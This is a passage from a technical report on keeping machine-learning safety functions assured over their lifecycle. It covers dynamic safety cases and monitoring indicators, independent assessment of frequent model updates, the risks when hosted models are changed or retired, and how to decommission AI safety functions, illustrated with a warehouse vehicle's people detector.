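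Denney and Pai define an indicator by a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the amount of operation over which to measure. In their example, an aircraft taxis itself with the help of a neural network, and the indicator allows one departure from the side of the runway per million taxi operations. If 10% of operations take place at dusk on a wet runway in poor visibility, they set the exposure for those conditions at 100,000 operations. This gives those conditions the whole allowance, since a million operations include 100,000 in those conditions. A designer who did the same for ten such sets of conditions would permit ten departures per million operations instead of one.

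For design B, the supplier could define an indicator as follows.

- Claim: the detector reports at least 99.8% of people while the vehicle can still stop with half a metre to spare.
- Metric: the number of late reports. A report is late if the scanner had already measured the person at 2.5 metres or more, but the detector reported them only once they were within 2.1 metres.
- Exposure: 10,000 encounters, which the fleet of 200 vehicles accumulates in less than two days.
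- Threshold: more than 30 late reports.

The claim allows 20 late reports in 10,000 encounters. A detector that performed exactly at that limit would exceed 20 by chance in about 44% of readings, but would exceed 30 in only about 1.4%. If the rate of late reports doubled, the count would exceed 30 about 94% of the time, so the supplier would probably have a warning within two days. The count excludes people who step out from behind a rack at close range because it requires the earlier scanner measurement.

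Most late reports would not lead to a scanner stop, because there is still enough room to brake when a person is reported at 1.9 metres. The indicator therefore shows a shrinking margin before stops become more frequent. It omits people the detector never reports, so the supplier must also keep counting scanner stops. Design A has no scanner to measure the distances, so its supplier would need another source, such as reviewed video.

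A margin can shrink for months without an accident, which makes it tempting to relax the threshold. Denney and Pai call this practical drift. In their example, an airport wants aircraft off the runway sooner, so operators let the neural network stay in control longer before a backup takes over. Nothing bad happens, and the looser practice begins to look safe. An indicator attached to a claim would detect the violation but not measure how much the risk had risen. Denney and Pai therefore also connect indicators to a risk model of the events that lead to an accident and the barriers meant to prevent it, and recalculate the risk from measurements.

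Other developers have applied indicators in tools and machinery. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* describes a tool that re-evaluates claims as new evidence arrives and reports the result to developers. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* looks for indicators in the safety case of collaborative robots, which work beside people, including features such as force and speed limits. A sensor can measure force directly, so claims about these limits are easier to monitor than claims about detecting people.

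### From designs to working systems

Rail has one of the more complete designs. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, describe the process planned by safe.trAIn, a German project on obstacle detection for a driverless regional train. MLOps is the practice of running model development, release and operation as one continuous process. Under the plan, a new model goes through these stages:

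1. Engineers test the model alone, and then with the rest of the software in simulation.
2. They repeat the tests with the real computer and sensors.
3. On a test track, the system first runs in shadow mode and then controls the train.
4. Independent assessors review the safety case, which contains the evidence from every earlier stage.
5. The train enters service, and monitoring data feed the next version.

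This was a process design, with no results from a working train. Zeller and colleagues' next steps were to build the automated pipeline and evaluate it in an industrial case. They also listed as an open problem how to adapt the safety case automatically when the data or operating conditions change. Automated testing alone would not solve this, because someone would still have to decide what the new results mean for each claim.

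Abeywickrama and colleagues automated part of that work. In their illustrative scenario, a robot inspects a nuclear store, slows down above one radiation limit and stops above a higher one. They verified a mathematical model of its behaviour with two model checkers, programs that examine every state the model can reach. When the properties or results in one checker change, their software regenerates the corresponding part of the argument, but engineers still have to link results from the other by hand. Abeywickrama and colleagues have implemented only the design-time part of the framework. The method also needs a precise specification, so it would suit the warehouse vehicle's braking logic far better than its people detector.

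Herd and Heinemann worked on a different problem, the confidence that a claim deserves between releases. Their detector, which looks for traffic cones at roadworks, found 2,334 cones in design-time tests and missed 106. They used subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With N observations in total, the formulas are

belief = successes / (N + 2), disbelief = failures / (N + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (N + 2).

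The tests give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of less than 0.001, although Herd and Heinemann then add uncertainty to allow for doubts about the dataset. If an engineer added 100 new observations with ten failures to the original counts, belief would fall only to 0.954, because the large amount of old evidence would outweigh the new failures. Herd and Heinemann's update rule instead moves belief to disbelief as soon as a violation appears, and restores belief gradually during trouble-free operation.

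This makes the confidence figure a better alarm but a worse estimate of reliability. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that the rule departs from ordinary Bayesian updating, so the supplier should not compare the figure with a SIL target. They demonstrated the rule in a driving simulator, which supplies the true position of every cone. A car on a real road would not have those positions, so its monitor would need another way to detect missed cones.

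The remaining proposals organise the work of updating but automate less of it. Lee and colleagues include continuous evolution among their reusable patterns for AI safety cases, to help developers manage updates and redeployment. They apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates government tenders, which is a real use but very different from a braking function. In *ARC-2*, a draft from the company Wybe Labs, Eide and Holt (2026) propose measuring how much a robot has changed from its certified baseline. They treat that baseline as a region of acceptable states and compare the current system with it rather than with the previous version.

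Eide and Holt distinguish a changed robot from a changed environment. If the robot's behaviour has moved outside the region, the operator restricts what it may do. If the surroundings have changed, the baseline is out of date and the robot needs recertification. The recertification tests must include every confirmed failure that led to it, so that the record of old faults is kept when the baseline changes. Eide and Holt concede that no single number measures the distance, and the proposal is conceptual.

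Nirujan and colleagues found a similar gap between design and use in their review of 44 studies of responsible AI in production. Many studies proposed architectures or prototypes, but fewer evaluated them in realistic production settings or over long periods. The four steps are technically plausible, but there is little evidence yet that they stop dangerous releases in practice.

### When the argument itself is wrong

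Automation can refresh the evidence every month without revealing that the argument has become wrong. Suppose warehouse staff start riding on a step at the back of the vehicle, where a false stop can throw them off. In the safety case, the supplier claims that false stops harm nobody and supports this with evidence that following vehicles keep a safe gap. They still do, so every formula is true and the pipeline releases the next version. The error is in inferring that false stops harm nobody because nothing hits the vehicle from behind, and new test data will not correct it.

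Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, describe a strict traditional view of such errors, in which an argument that needs an update after operation was invalid from the start. This is fair if riders were foreseeable, because the supplier should have stated the assumption that nobody rides, but too harsh if the customer introduced a practice that nobody could have expected. In either case, a change to the argument deserves far more attention than a new set of test results, and a supplier who restructures the argument every month should suspect a problem with the design.

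Despite the objection, indicators at different levels of the tree can expose a bad argument. If riders are falling off while the indicators for detection, braking and following distance all stay within their limits, the fault must lie in the reasoning that connects those claims to safety, or in something the case left out. But this check works only after injuries or near misses, and only if staff report them.

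People have to look for the other errors, and they are not naturally good at it. Hawkins's *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice, along with assurance added after the design is finished and safety cases written as a paperwork exercise. A screen that shows every claim turning green each month could make all of these worse. It is better to appoint someone to write down reasons a claim might be false, known as defeaters, and to require an answer to each. The supplier could do this twice a year and after any incident or new use of the vehicles.

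A numerical confidence score is a poor substitute for that exercise. *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases*, a thesis from the University of Victoria, criticises quantitative methods for being unable to handle defeaters (challenges to a claim) and for relying on subjective inputs. Herd and Heinemann's update rule partly addresses the first criticism, since it borrows an operator designed to represent such challenges. However, someone still has to think of a challenge, such as the rider, before the operator can represent it.

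### Independent assessment of frequent updates

IEC 61508 requires an independent functional safety assessment, with more independence when the consequences of failure are more serious. Assessors need time to read the case, question the developers and look for what they overlooked, so railway software updates normally come months or years apart, as Zeller and colleagues report. They raise two open questions: how a team can deliver the necessary documents after every iteration, and how assessors can reuse earlier results when the system has changed.

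If each assessment took three months, the supplier could still release a version every month by running three assessments at once. But it would pay for twelve assessments a year, and each version would still be delayed by three months. Staff received dark jackets in May, so a detector trained on May's images would reach the vehicles around September. Assessing every version can therefore keep an older, less suitable model in use. There are three main ways to reduce the delay.

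| Option | Who already does something similar | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the process | FDA, through change plans, and the authorities that certify vehicle update systems under UN Regulation 156 | One flaw in the process affects every version |
| Assess a sample of versions | Inspectors of mass-produced goods | Bad versions between samples go unexamined |
| Assess changes above a threshold | Product regulators with rules on significant changes | A small measured change can be dangerous |

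Assessing the retraining process rather than each version suits suppliers who retrain in the same way each month, because they can release each version without waiting for a new assessment. But if the assessor overlooks a gap in the test set, every later version will be tested with the same gap. Changes to the pipeline's own software also need assessment, because a faulty release check could approve an unsafe version.

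Sampling lets the assessor examine real models as well as the procedure. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, calls for periodic or event-driven revalidation, and sampling could provide the periodic part. If the assessor picks one version in four at random, a fault confined to a single version has a 75% chance of being missed. A fault that persists through six versions has about an 18% chance (0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18), provided that the assessor would recognise it. Results may also come too late. If a three-month assessment starts at release, the vehicles will have stopped using that version two months before the assessment ends.

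A threshold concentrates the assessor's time on larger changes. Abeywickrama and colleagues similarly support automating the work on low-impact claims and leaving high-stakes ones to people. But impact is hard to measure. In design B, the change that raised scanner stops from 0.5 to 5 per vehicle a year lowered the detection rate by less than 0.05 percentage points, which would fall below almost any practical threshold. The supplier also measures the impact itself, and has a commercial reason to want a low result.

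The options work better together because their weaknesses differ. For design B, an assessor could examine the process once a year, review any release that exceeds a limit on new errors or changes the argument, and review a random sample of the others. Kapusta and colleagues make a declaration of assurance depend on continued maintenance. The same condition would be sensible here, with approval lapsing if the supplier stops monitoring or refuses a sample. This arrangement is defensible for design B because the scanner still protects people from most errors in an unassessed version. In design A, it would leave people protected only by a model that no independent person had examined, so the supplier should accept a slower release cycle instead.

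## When a supplier changes or retires the underlying model

An assessor can sample a supplier's releases only if the supplier decides when each release happens. A product maker loses that control if it builds on a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, that another company hosts, updates and withdraws. The product maker still has every duty under the safety standard, but it can only access the model over the internet and never holds the weights, so it cannot keep the baseline fixed.

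A hosted model is a poor choice for the warehouse vehicle's braking, because the detector has only 0.3 seconds to recognise a person and an internet connection can fail. It could do slower work, such as reading the fault reports that warehouse staff type and locking a vehicle whenever a report describes weak brakes. If the model fails to recognise "takes a while to pull up" as a description of weak brakes, a dangerous vehicle stays in use. The vehicle's supplier is the product maker in this case, so this section calls it the "vehicle maker" and calls the firm that hosts the model the "model company".

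### Four kinds of change

| Event | Lifecycle duty | Time to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes behind an unchanged name | Modification, but the change comes before the impact analysis | None |
| The model company announces a new version and keeps the old one | Modification, when the vehicle maker chooses | Until the old version's retirement |
| The model company schedules a retirement | Modification if there is a replacement, decommissioning if not | From about two weeks to six months |
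| The model company suspends the model | Operating limits for a fault, then modification or decommissioning | None, so the fallback must already exist |

A model change is easiest to handle when the supplier announces it as a new version. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both models and compare the outputs, delay and cost before switching, which is a basic form of the behavioural comparison that any retrained version needs. However, the release of a new version often leads the supplier to set a retirement date for the old one. Under terms it published in May 2026, Google Cloud announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out.

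A silent change is the hardest to manage, because the vehicle maker has to discover it. The maker could send the model the same 200 stored reports every night and count the answers that differ from a recorded set. Hosted models often vary a little between identical requests, so suppose an unchanged model gives an average of one different answer a night and a changed model gives six. If the vehicle maker investigates at four or more, and the differences are independent, it will have a false alarm about once in 53 nights and about an 85% chance of noticing a change on the first night. A change that affected only rare phrases about brakes could still go undetected.

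Such checks have become harder to set up. Developers used to reduce random variation with a setting called temperature. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists this setting as removed from the 21 October 2026 version of the API (the interface through which software sends requests), and newer Claude models reject unusual temperature values even through older API versions. A replacement model may therefore reject requests that its predecessor accepted, as well as answer differently.

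### Notice periods

Version pinning means naming an exact version in every request, so that a new release does not replace it automatically. A pinned version lasts only until the model company retires it. The terms below are for direct API customers. The Google row combines Google's model list with its *Gemini deprecations* (June 2026).

| Company | Generally available models | Preview models | After the date |
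|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants and image models | Sometimes only 2 weeks | Standard requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | No separate period | Requests fail |
| Google | Advance notice, with no stated minimum | At least 2 weeks | Requests fail or go to a newer model |

OpenAI's notice periods do not apply if safety or compliance requires a faster withdrawal. They may not cover every established model either. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months later. A poster on OpenAI's developer forum complained in a thread title that this was "without required notice". OpenAI does not explain in its list why the six-month period did not apply.

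Anthropic keeps close to its minimum notice period. On 23 November 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. Its retirement dates apply only to the platforms it operates, and it warns that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service set their own.

Customers who use a model through an intermediary may also get less notice than the supplier gave. DigitalOcean, a cloud host, normally emails customers 14 days before it retires a model, though it may adjust this period for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Make, which sells workflow automation, told its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows built on Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Anthropic had given 62 days' notice, and Make's customers had the days that remained when Make's message reached them.

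A supplier can end retraining on a hosted model before it retires the model. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI's existing customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs, in which they train a hosted model further on their own examples. They can keep using their fine-tuned versions until the base model is retired. A vehicle maker that fine-tuned the report reader every month would be left with its last version and could no longer fine-tune it to correct drift.

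### When an old name leads to a new model

On 8 October 2026, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for only eight weeks. Google's release log has no earlier notice of either change, although customers may have received one by email. A few months earlier, Google had recommended that most production applications name a specific stable model, because stable models "usually don't change".

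Rerouting requests to another model is better than returning an error for most applications, but worse for a safety function. The vehicle's software can detect a failed request and ask a person to read the reports, whereas rerouted requests still return answers in the expected form, from a model that nobody has validated for the job. Functional safety engineers generally prefer failures that the system can detect. If each answer identifies the model that produced it, the software can restore that protection by rejecting answers from any version other than the validated one.

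The same model name may refer to different models even within one company. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.5 Flash as supported models in an entry dated 16 November. A test on one Google service may therefore be poor evidence about a model with the same name on another.

Model names that always point to the newest release are even less suitable. Google changes the model behind a "latest" name after two weeks' notice by email. In January 2026 it pointed the latest Flash name to a preview model, so customers using that name would have moved to a model that was not a stable release.

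Suppliers can also move announced dates earlier or later. On 18 September, Google stated that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party copy of Google's log, Google then announced on 2 November that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. This gave users 29 days' notice of a move to a different model family and of changes to the interface. Google Cloud recorded in September that it had extended the life of one Gemini image model from October 2026 to March 2027.

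### How long revalidation takes

Suppose the vehicle maker moves the report reader to a new model and does the work in sequence.

| Work | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Impact analysis and authorisation | 2 |
| Changes to instructions and software | 3 |
| Testing and review of new errors | 3 |
| Independent assessment | 13 |
| Staged release | 3 |
| Total | 24 |

With these illustrative durations, OpenAI's six months' notice would leave about two weeks to spare. Anthropic's 60 days, less than nine weeks, would be too short even if the vehicle maker skipped the independent assessment. Replaying 1,000 stored reports to a new model might take an hour, so a text function is much quicker to test than a braking function. But most of the 24 weeks is spent on human judgement, which faster testing does not shorten.

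In the US, medical device makers may also need to make a new submission to the FDA before switching to a replacement model. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days of its own review time, so a supplier's 60-day notice could expire before the agency answers, even if the manufacturer submits on the first day. A change plan for this case is hard to write because the manufacturer cannot describe or test a model that does not exist yet.

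The mismatch between how long models are available and how long machines stay in service is larger. The dated version of GPT-5 in OpenAI's API will have lasted 16 months when it shuts down in December 2026, and the first Claude Opus 4 lasted 13 months. If each model lasted 15 months, a machine with a 20-year life, the middle of Lundteigen's range for safety systems, would need 15 model replacements. Revalidation would take almost seven of those 20 years, at 24 weeks per replacement.

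### GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Cursor

A supplier can retire a model from its own applications and from its API at different times, so a product maker has to follow the notices for the exact service it uses. For example, OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from some of its products in 2026, but its November list of upcoming API shutdowns includes a cybersecurity preview of GPT-5.5 and not the general model.

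A model's retirement date concerns permanent withdrawal and does not guarantee continuous service until then. Claude Fable 5 was suspended soon after its launch in June 2026, but Anthropic lists it as active, with retirement no sooner than 9 June 2027, and the list does not record the interruption. A vehicle maker that needs an availability figure for its safety case therefore has to keep its own record of failed requests.

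A supplier can also end one customer's access while continuing to sell the model to others. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool. SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor that month, Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposes ending access on 12 November and describes these 76 days as the longest notice the contract allowed. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it was ending supply because it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service.

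Developers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own API accounts, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). They could also switch to another company's model and judge the results as they worked. Warehouse staff cannot judge a new fault-report reader that way, because a missed brake fault looks the same as no fault.

None of these products performed a safety function, so the cases don't show how often a withdrawal would injure someone. A customer using a model for a safety function might also negotiate better terms than the public ones. But loss of the model is still a foreseeable event for a hazard analysis, because the same causes would apply. A change of ownership at a machine builder could trigger the same kind of contract clause, and a model company that withdraws a model for safety reasons has little reason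 to keep it running for one customer.

### What the model company has to provide

Since 2010, IEC 61508 has allowed developers to use existing software in a safety function if it follows one of several compliance routes and comes with a safety manual. The manual identifies the software's version and configuration, and covers matters such as known faults and compatibility with earlier versions, precisely enough for someone to assess the function that relies on it. A retirement schedule gives a customer almost none of this information. Without a manual, the vehicle maker would have to produce the missing evidence itself, but it cannot inspect the weights or how the model company trained them.

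Article 25 of the EU AI Act addresses cooperation more directly by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The article sets no minimum notice for withdrawing a component, so the parties would have to include one in their agreement. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, Article 25 does not apply yet, and it will not apply directly to the warehouse vehicle.

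Article 25 also makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it gives a general-purpose AI system a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then cooperate closely with that company, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A clause in the terms of use can therefore remove much of the help a product maker was counting on.

Becoming the provider of the model itself takes far more. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Suppose the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so that the limit is 10²⁵. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters three times over on 10,000 reports of 500 tokens (word fragments) each takes roughly

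6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁶ × 3 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁸ operations,

or about a millionth of the limit. The fine-tuner would almost never take on the model company's duties. If its product is high-risk, it would still be responsible for the finished system, including behaviour that came from a model it did not train and cannot keep.

### Remedies

A vehicle maker should at least pin the model version. Pinning prevents some unplanned changes and gives each test a named version to refer to, but a name is weaker than a baseline. If the vehicle maker had its own copy of the weight file, it could compute a hash, a short code that changes if the file does, and check it on every start. With a hosted model, it has to trust the model company that the name still refers to the same weights and that the filters and instructions around them haven't changed.

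Stored weights help only if somebody can run them. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but requests to a retired model fail in the meantime. OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which is more useful for continuity than stored weights alone. Before release, a vehicle maker would need a contract term that provides such capacity for at least the 24 weeks that revalidation takes.

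In escrow, an independent party holds a copy of the model and releases it if a stated event occurs, such as bankruptcy or withdrawal of the service. For a hosted model, the deposit would need to include the weights, the software that runs them, the surrounding filters and a description of the hardware. The vehicle maker should restore the deposit once and rerun its tests, since an untested copy may be incomplete. Model companies are unlikely to deposit their most valuable asset for a small customer, and a model withdrawn as unsafe should not be restored from escrow.

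An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, solves more of the problem. The vehicle maker can download a copy, record its hash and run it for as long as suitable hardware lasts. This gives the maker a fixed baseline and control over when to change it, but the maker also has to provide the computers, repair security faults and monitor for drift. It also needs to keep a private copy, because a company hosting an open-weight model can withdraw it on its own schedule.

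Every arrangement needs a tested fallback that can be sustained. Suppose the fleet of 200 vehicles produces 40 fault reports a day, two of them about brakes. Locking every vehicle with a report is safe for an hour, but within a week the warehouse would have few vehicles left and managers would start overriding the locks. Having a person review each report for two minutes would take 80 minutes a day, which the vehicle maker could sustain for 24 weeks. A second validated model from a different company would cost less to run, but it needs its own tests for every release, and its supplier may retire it in the same season.

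A function that people rely on for protection should usually run on a model whose weights the product maker holds, or on conventional logic. A hosted model is easier to justify where losing or replacing it leaves the protection intact, as with a tool that only sorts fault reports for a person who reads them all. Even then, the vehicle maker should rehearse the fallback by switching the model off for a day, because staff who have stopped reading the reports closely may need practice.

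## Decommissioning: removing a safety function from service

When a model company withdraws a hosted model and no replacement passes its tests, the product maker has to take the function out of service. A supplier that holds its own model weights will eventually face the same task, because cameras go out of production and better protections come on sale. People may have relied on the function for years, and removing a protection can create hazards, so IEC 61508 requires a safety analysis before any dismantling.

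### The decommissioning clause

IEC's 1997 draft sets out six steps.

1. Impact analysis. Engineers assess what the removal could do to every safety-related system associated with the machine. They must also consider adjacent machines and their safety systems, and do enough hazard and risk analysis to decide which lifecycle stages to repeat.
2. Request. The work may start only after an authorised request under the company's safety management procedures.
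3. Authorisation. Permission to go ahead depends on the results of the impact analysis.
4. Plan. Before the removal, the team writes procedures for closing down the safety systems and for dismantling them.
5. Return. If the removal affects the functional safety of any safety-related system, the work goes back to the appropriate earlier stage, and the team repeats the stages that follow.
6. Record. A dated log of the work refers to the plan and the impact analysis.

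Most of this matches the procedure for modifications. The main additions are the closing-down plan and the duty to look at adjacent machines. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's people detector also signals a robot arm beside the aisle to slow down when someone approaches. If the supplier removes the detector, the arm may keep moving at full speed next to people. The customer's own engineers may have added that connection, so the supplier would have to visit the site to find it.

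According to notes in the draft, safety requirements during decommissioning may differ from those in normal operation, and the analysis may show that a different SIL is needed. The independent functional safety assessment also covers this stage. If the worst outcome is one death, the draft highly recommends that the assessor be at least an independent person, or an independent department where the technology is new or complex. If several people could die, the minimum is an independent department or an outside organisation.

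The clause has a gap because its stated objective covers decommissioning the machine, not removing the safety system alone. If a customer scraps a vehicle, the main hazard, a heavy vehicle in motion, disappears with it. If the supplier removes only the detector and the vehicle keeps running, the situation is more dangerous because the hazard remains without the protection, yet on a strict reading this is a modification. The two procedures are similar enough for a supplier to follow both, using the more detailed request from the modification clause and the closing-down plan from the decommissioning clause. IEC's 2025 draft keeps the decommissioning clause and does not mention it in its list of significant changes, so the third edition may well leave the gap open.

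### Suspension, recall, end of support and abandonment

Decommissioning is the planned, permanent removal of a system or function from service. Several other events look similar from the warehouse floor.

| Event | What happens to the function | Who is responsible for it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | It stops until stated conditions are met | The owner or supplier |
| Return to an earlier version | It continues with older weights | The supplier |
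| Recall | It usually returns after a repair or replacement | The manufacturer |
| End of support | It may keep running without updates or repairs | The owner, often without the means to maintain it |
| Abandonment | It runs until something breaks | Nobody in practice |
| Decommissioning | It ends by decision | The owner, until the removal is complete |

A suspension can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. If a customer suspends automatic driving "until the next update" and the update never arrives, staff will adapt, spare parts will go missing and the function will have ended without an impact analysis. An owner can prevent this by giving every suspension a review date, on which somebody must either restart the function or begin decommissioning it.

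End of support is a particular problem for a learned system. Without retraining, a people detector may become less reliable as drift continues, whereas a relay works as before until it wears out. The supplier should therefore announce the end of support as a safety matter and tell customers how long they may keep using the last version.

### Does a new monthly version decommission the old one?

Replacing one model version with another arguably counts as decommissioning. When the April detector replaces the March detector, the supplier permanently takes an identified, approved item out of service. Somebody has to decide what happens to its weights and records, and make sure no vehicle still runs it. Another system may also depend on that exact version, as when a ward alarm uses thresholds chosen for one version of a risk score.

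The argument against treating each release as a decommissioning is that nobody in the aisle loses any protection, since the vehicle still brakes for people. IEC's procedure for modifications already requires an impact analysis of the change. Decommissioning at every release would also add twelve closing-down plans a year, and engineers who write twelve nearly identical plans may give little attention to the one that matters. *Decommission*, from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, supports this position. It applies the word to an entire AI production system and treats retiring a model as a separate activity that can happen earlier in the system's life.

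The second answer is better for safety duties, provided that the supplier distinguishes retiring a version, which ends the use of one set of weights, from retiring a function, which ends a protection that people rely on. A monthly release normally retires a version. The modification procedure covers this, but the leftover weights and data still need proper disposal.

Some releases both update a safety function and retire part of it. Suppose the March detector recognises people on ladders, and the supplier drops that ability from April's requirements to reduce false stops. The supplier has retired part of the safety function, even if the release notes describe an ordinary update. If anyone will lose a protection that they had the day before, the supplier should carry out the decommissioning analysis for that part of the function, whatever the release is called.

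The distinction between retiring a version and ending the safety function is less useful for a system that learns in service, because such a system has no separate versions to retire. The function can still end, and the system can also gradually lose part of it through its own learning, without anyone requesting the change.

### Lost skills

When a model is retired, the people who take over its task may no longer be as good at it as they were before the model arrived. Plans often assume that people will take over, and *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* gives a return to manual review as an example. It also warns that removing a model suddenly, without giving people time to adapt, is a risk.

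In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues found evidence that doctors may lose skill after working with AI. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. If a hospital removed its AI and assumed that detection would return to 28.4%, it could find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 than it had predicted.

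In the warehouse, the relevant skill is looking before stepping into an aisle. People who have seen vehicles stop reliably for five years may look less often, though no comparable figures exist here. The impact analysis should therefore measure how people behave now instead of using observations from before the vehicles arrived.

### Models trained on the detector's outputs

The detector may have labelled images for other models. For example, a customer could have used its labels to train a model that opens a fire door when someone approaches with a load. Removing the detector does not change the door model at first, but the customer loses its source of new labels and may be unable to retrain the door model when conditions change. The door model also keeps any systematic errors it learned from the old labels.

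NIST, the US standards institute, recommends that decommissioning policies cover the upstream systems that supply data to the system being retired and the downstream systems that use its outputs. A list of live connections will include the robot arm but not the door model, which was trained on the detector's outputs in the past. The supplier would need to ask customers what they have built from those outputs.

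### Fixed guards that depend on the model

Design B's laser scanner can stop the vehicle without the camera model, so removing the model might seem harmless. In fact, the scanner normally acts on only 0.5 of the 10,000 occasions a year when the vehicle has to brake for people. Without the model, it would have to act on all of them. If it has a fresh 1 in 1,000 chance of failure each time, the expected number of dangerous events is

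10,000 × 0.001 = 10 a year

for a single vehicle, compared with one in 2,000 years before the removal.

If the scanner's failures are instead hidden hardware faults that arise 0.002 times a year, nearly every fault would cause exactly one event before a repair. That gives about 0.002 events a year, roughly five times the earlier figure of 0.0004. Engineers need to find out which calculation is closer to the truth before removing the model.

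Removing an AI system can be dangerous even if the law does not classify it as fulfilling a safety function. The recitals to the European Union's 2026 Omnibus explain that a system fulfils a safety function, for the purposes of the AI Act, if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. They exclude systems intended only for convenience or better performance. A provider might sell the design B detector to make driving smoother, but removing it could still make the vehicle far more dangerous.

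### Copies left behind

After a supplier deletes a model from its servers, copies may remain in vehicles that no longer connect to the network. Some of these vehicles may be in storage, on loan or with a second owner. If one returns to service a year later, it will run the retired detector without monitoring.

An old function that is still installed can be dangerous even when everyone believes it is off. In 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release, according to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The firm had stopped using a trading function years earlier but left its code on the servers. New software reused the setting that had once switched the function on. A technician had not copied the new software to one of the eight servers, so that server ran the retired function. The program involved no machine learning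 and caused only financial harm, but a similar error could reactivate a retired braking model.

The supplier could make each vehicle's permission to drive expire after 30 days unless the supplier renews it. A forgotten vehicle would not start. This suits a pallet vehicle, which can safely stay parked, but not a medical device that a patient depends on. The expiry must also take effect before a journey begins, because a vehicle that loses its detector halfway down an aisle is worse than one that keeps using an old version.

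AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, can leave processes running after they are retired. In an addendum on agents, the Digital Transformation Agency requires Australian government agencies to shut down each agent's processes and remove or repurpose its tools and resources.

### Requirements in other standards and guidance

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) contains the closest AI counterpart to IEC's clause. Under *Statement 40*, an agency must define what it is shutting down and why, analyse the impact, and tell affected people about the schedule and the alternatives. *Statement 41* requires it to disable dedicated components and securely shut down or reconfigure shared ones. The impact analysis covers business operations, stakeholders and compliance, but the standard does not require a hazard analysis of nearby machines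 or a return to an earlier design stage.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework covers decommissioning in GOVERN 1.7, which calls for processes to phase out AI systems safely and without increasing risk. The suggested policies cover users' concerns, business continuity, dependent systems and migration to a replacement. NIST also warns against indiscriminate deletion. These are good topics for a policy, but the organisation has to work out the order of the steps and who authorises them. Further NIST guidance, as copied on the third-party site myctrl.tools, adds that organisations should include thresholds for deactivating components in their monitoring and prepare contingency options for temporary and permanent removal.

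The international AI standards give less detail on this point. ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI concepts and terms, names retirement as the final stage of a system's life but does not give instructions for carrying it out. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), the final draft of standard 5338, describes a separate disposal process in no more than two pages. For safety-critical systems, it refers readers to TR 5469, which contains no requirements.

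The transport standards have more to do with safety. EN 50126, the railway standard for reliability and safety, makes decommissioning the last phase of its lifecycle. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls for decommissioning instructions to prevent harm when someone dismantles a vehicle, for example by disabling an airbag that could fire at a mechanic. That hazard is different from the loss of a protection in a vehicle that stays on the road. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) identifies which parts of the standard machine learning affects. From the part on operation and decommissioning, it singles out only the monitoring of products after release.

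### Article 20 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider with reason to consider that its high-risk system breaches the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes at once and inform the authorities. The article does not include a shutdown procedure.

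Under the Act's definitions, a withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a recall aims to get it back from users, take it out of service or disable it. A withdrawal alone would therefore not stop vehicles already operating in warehouses.

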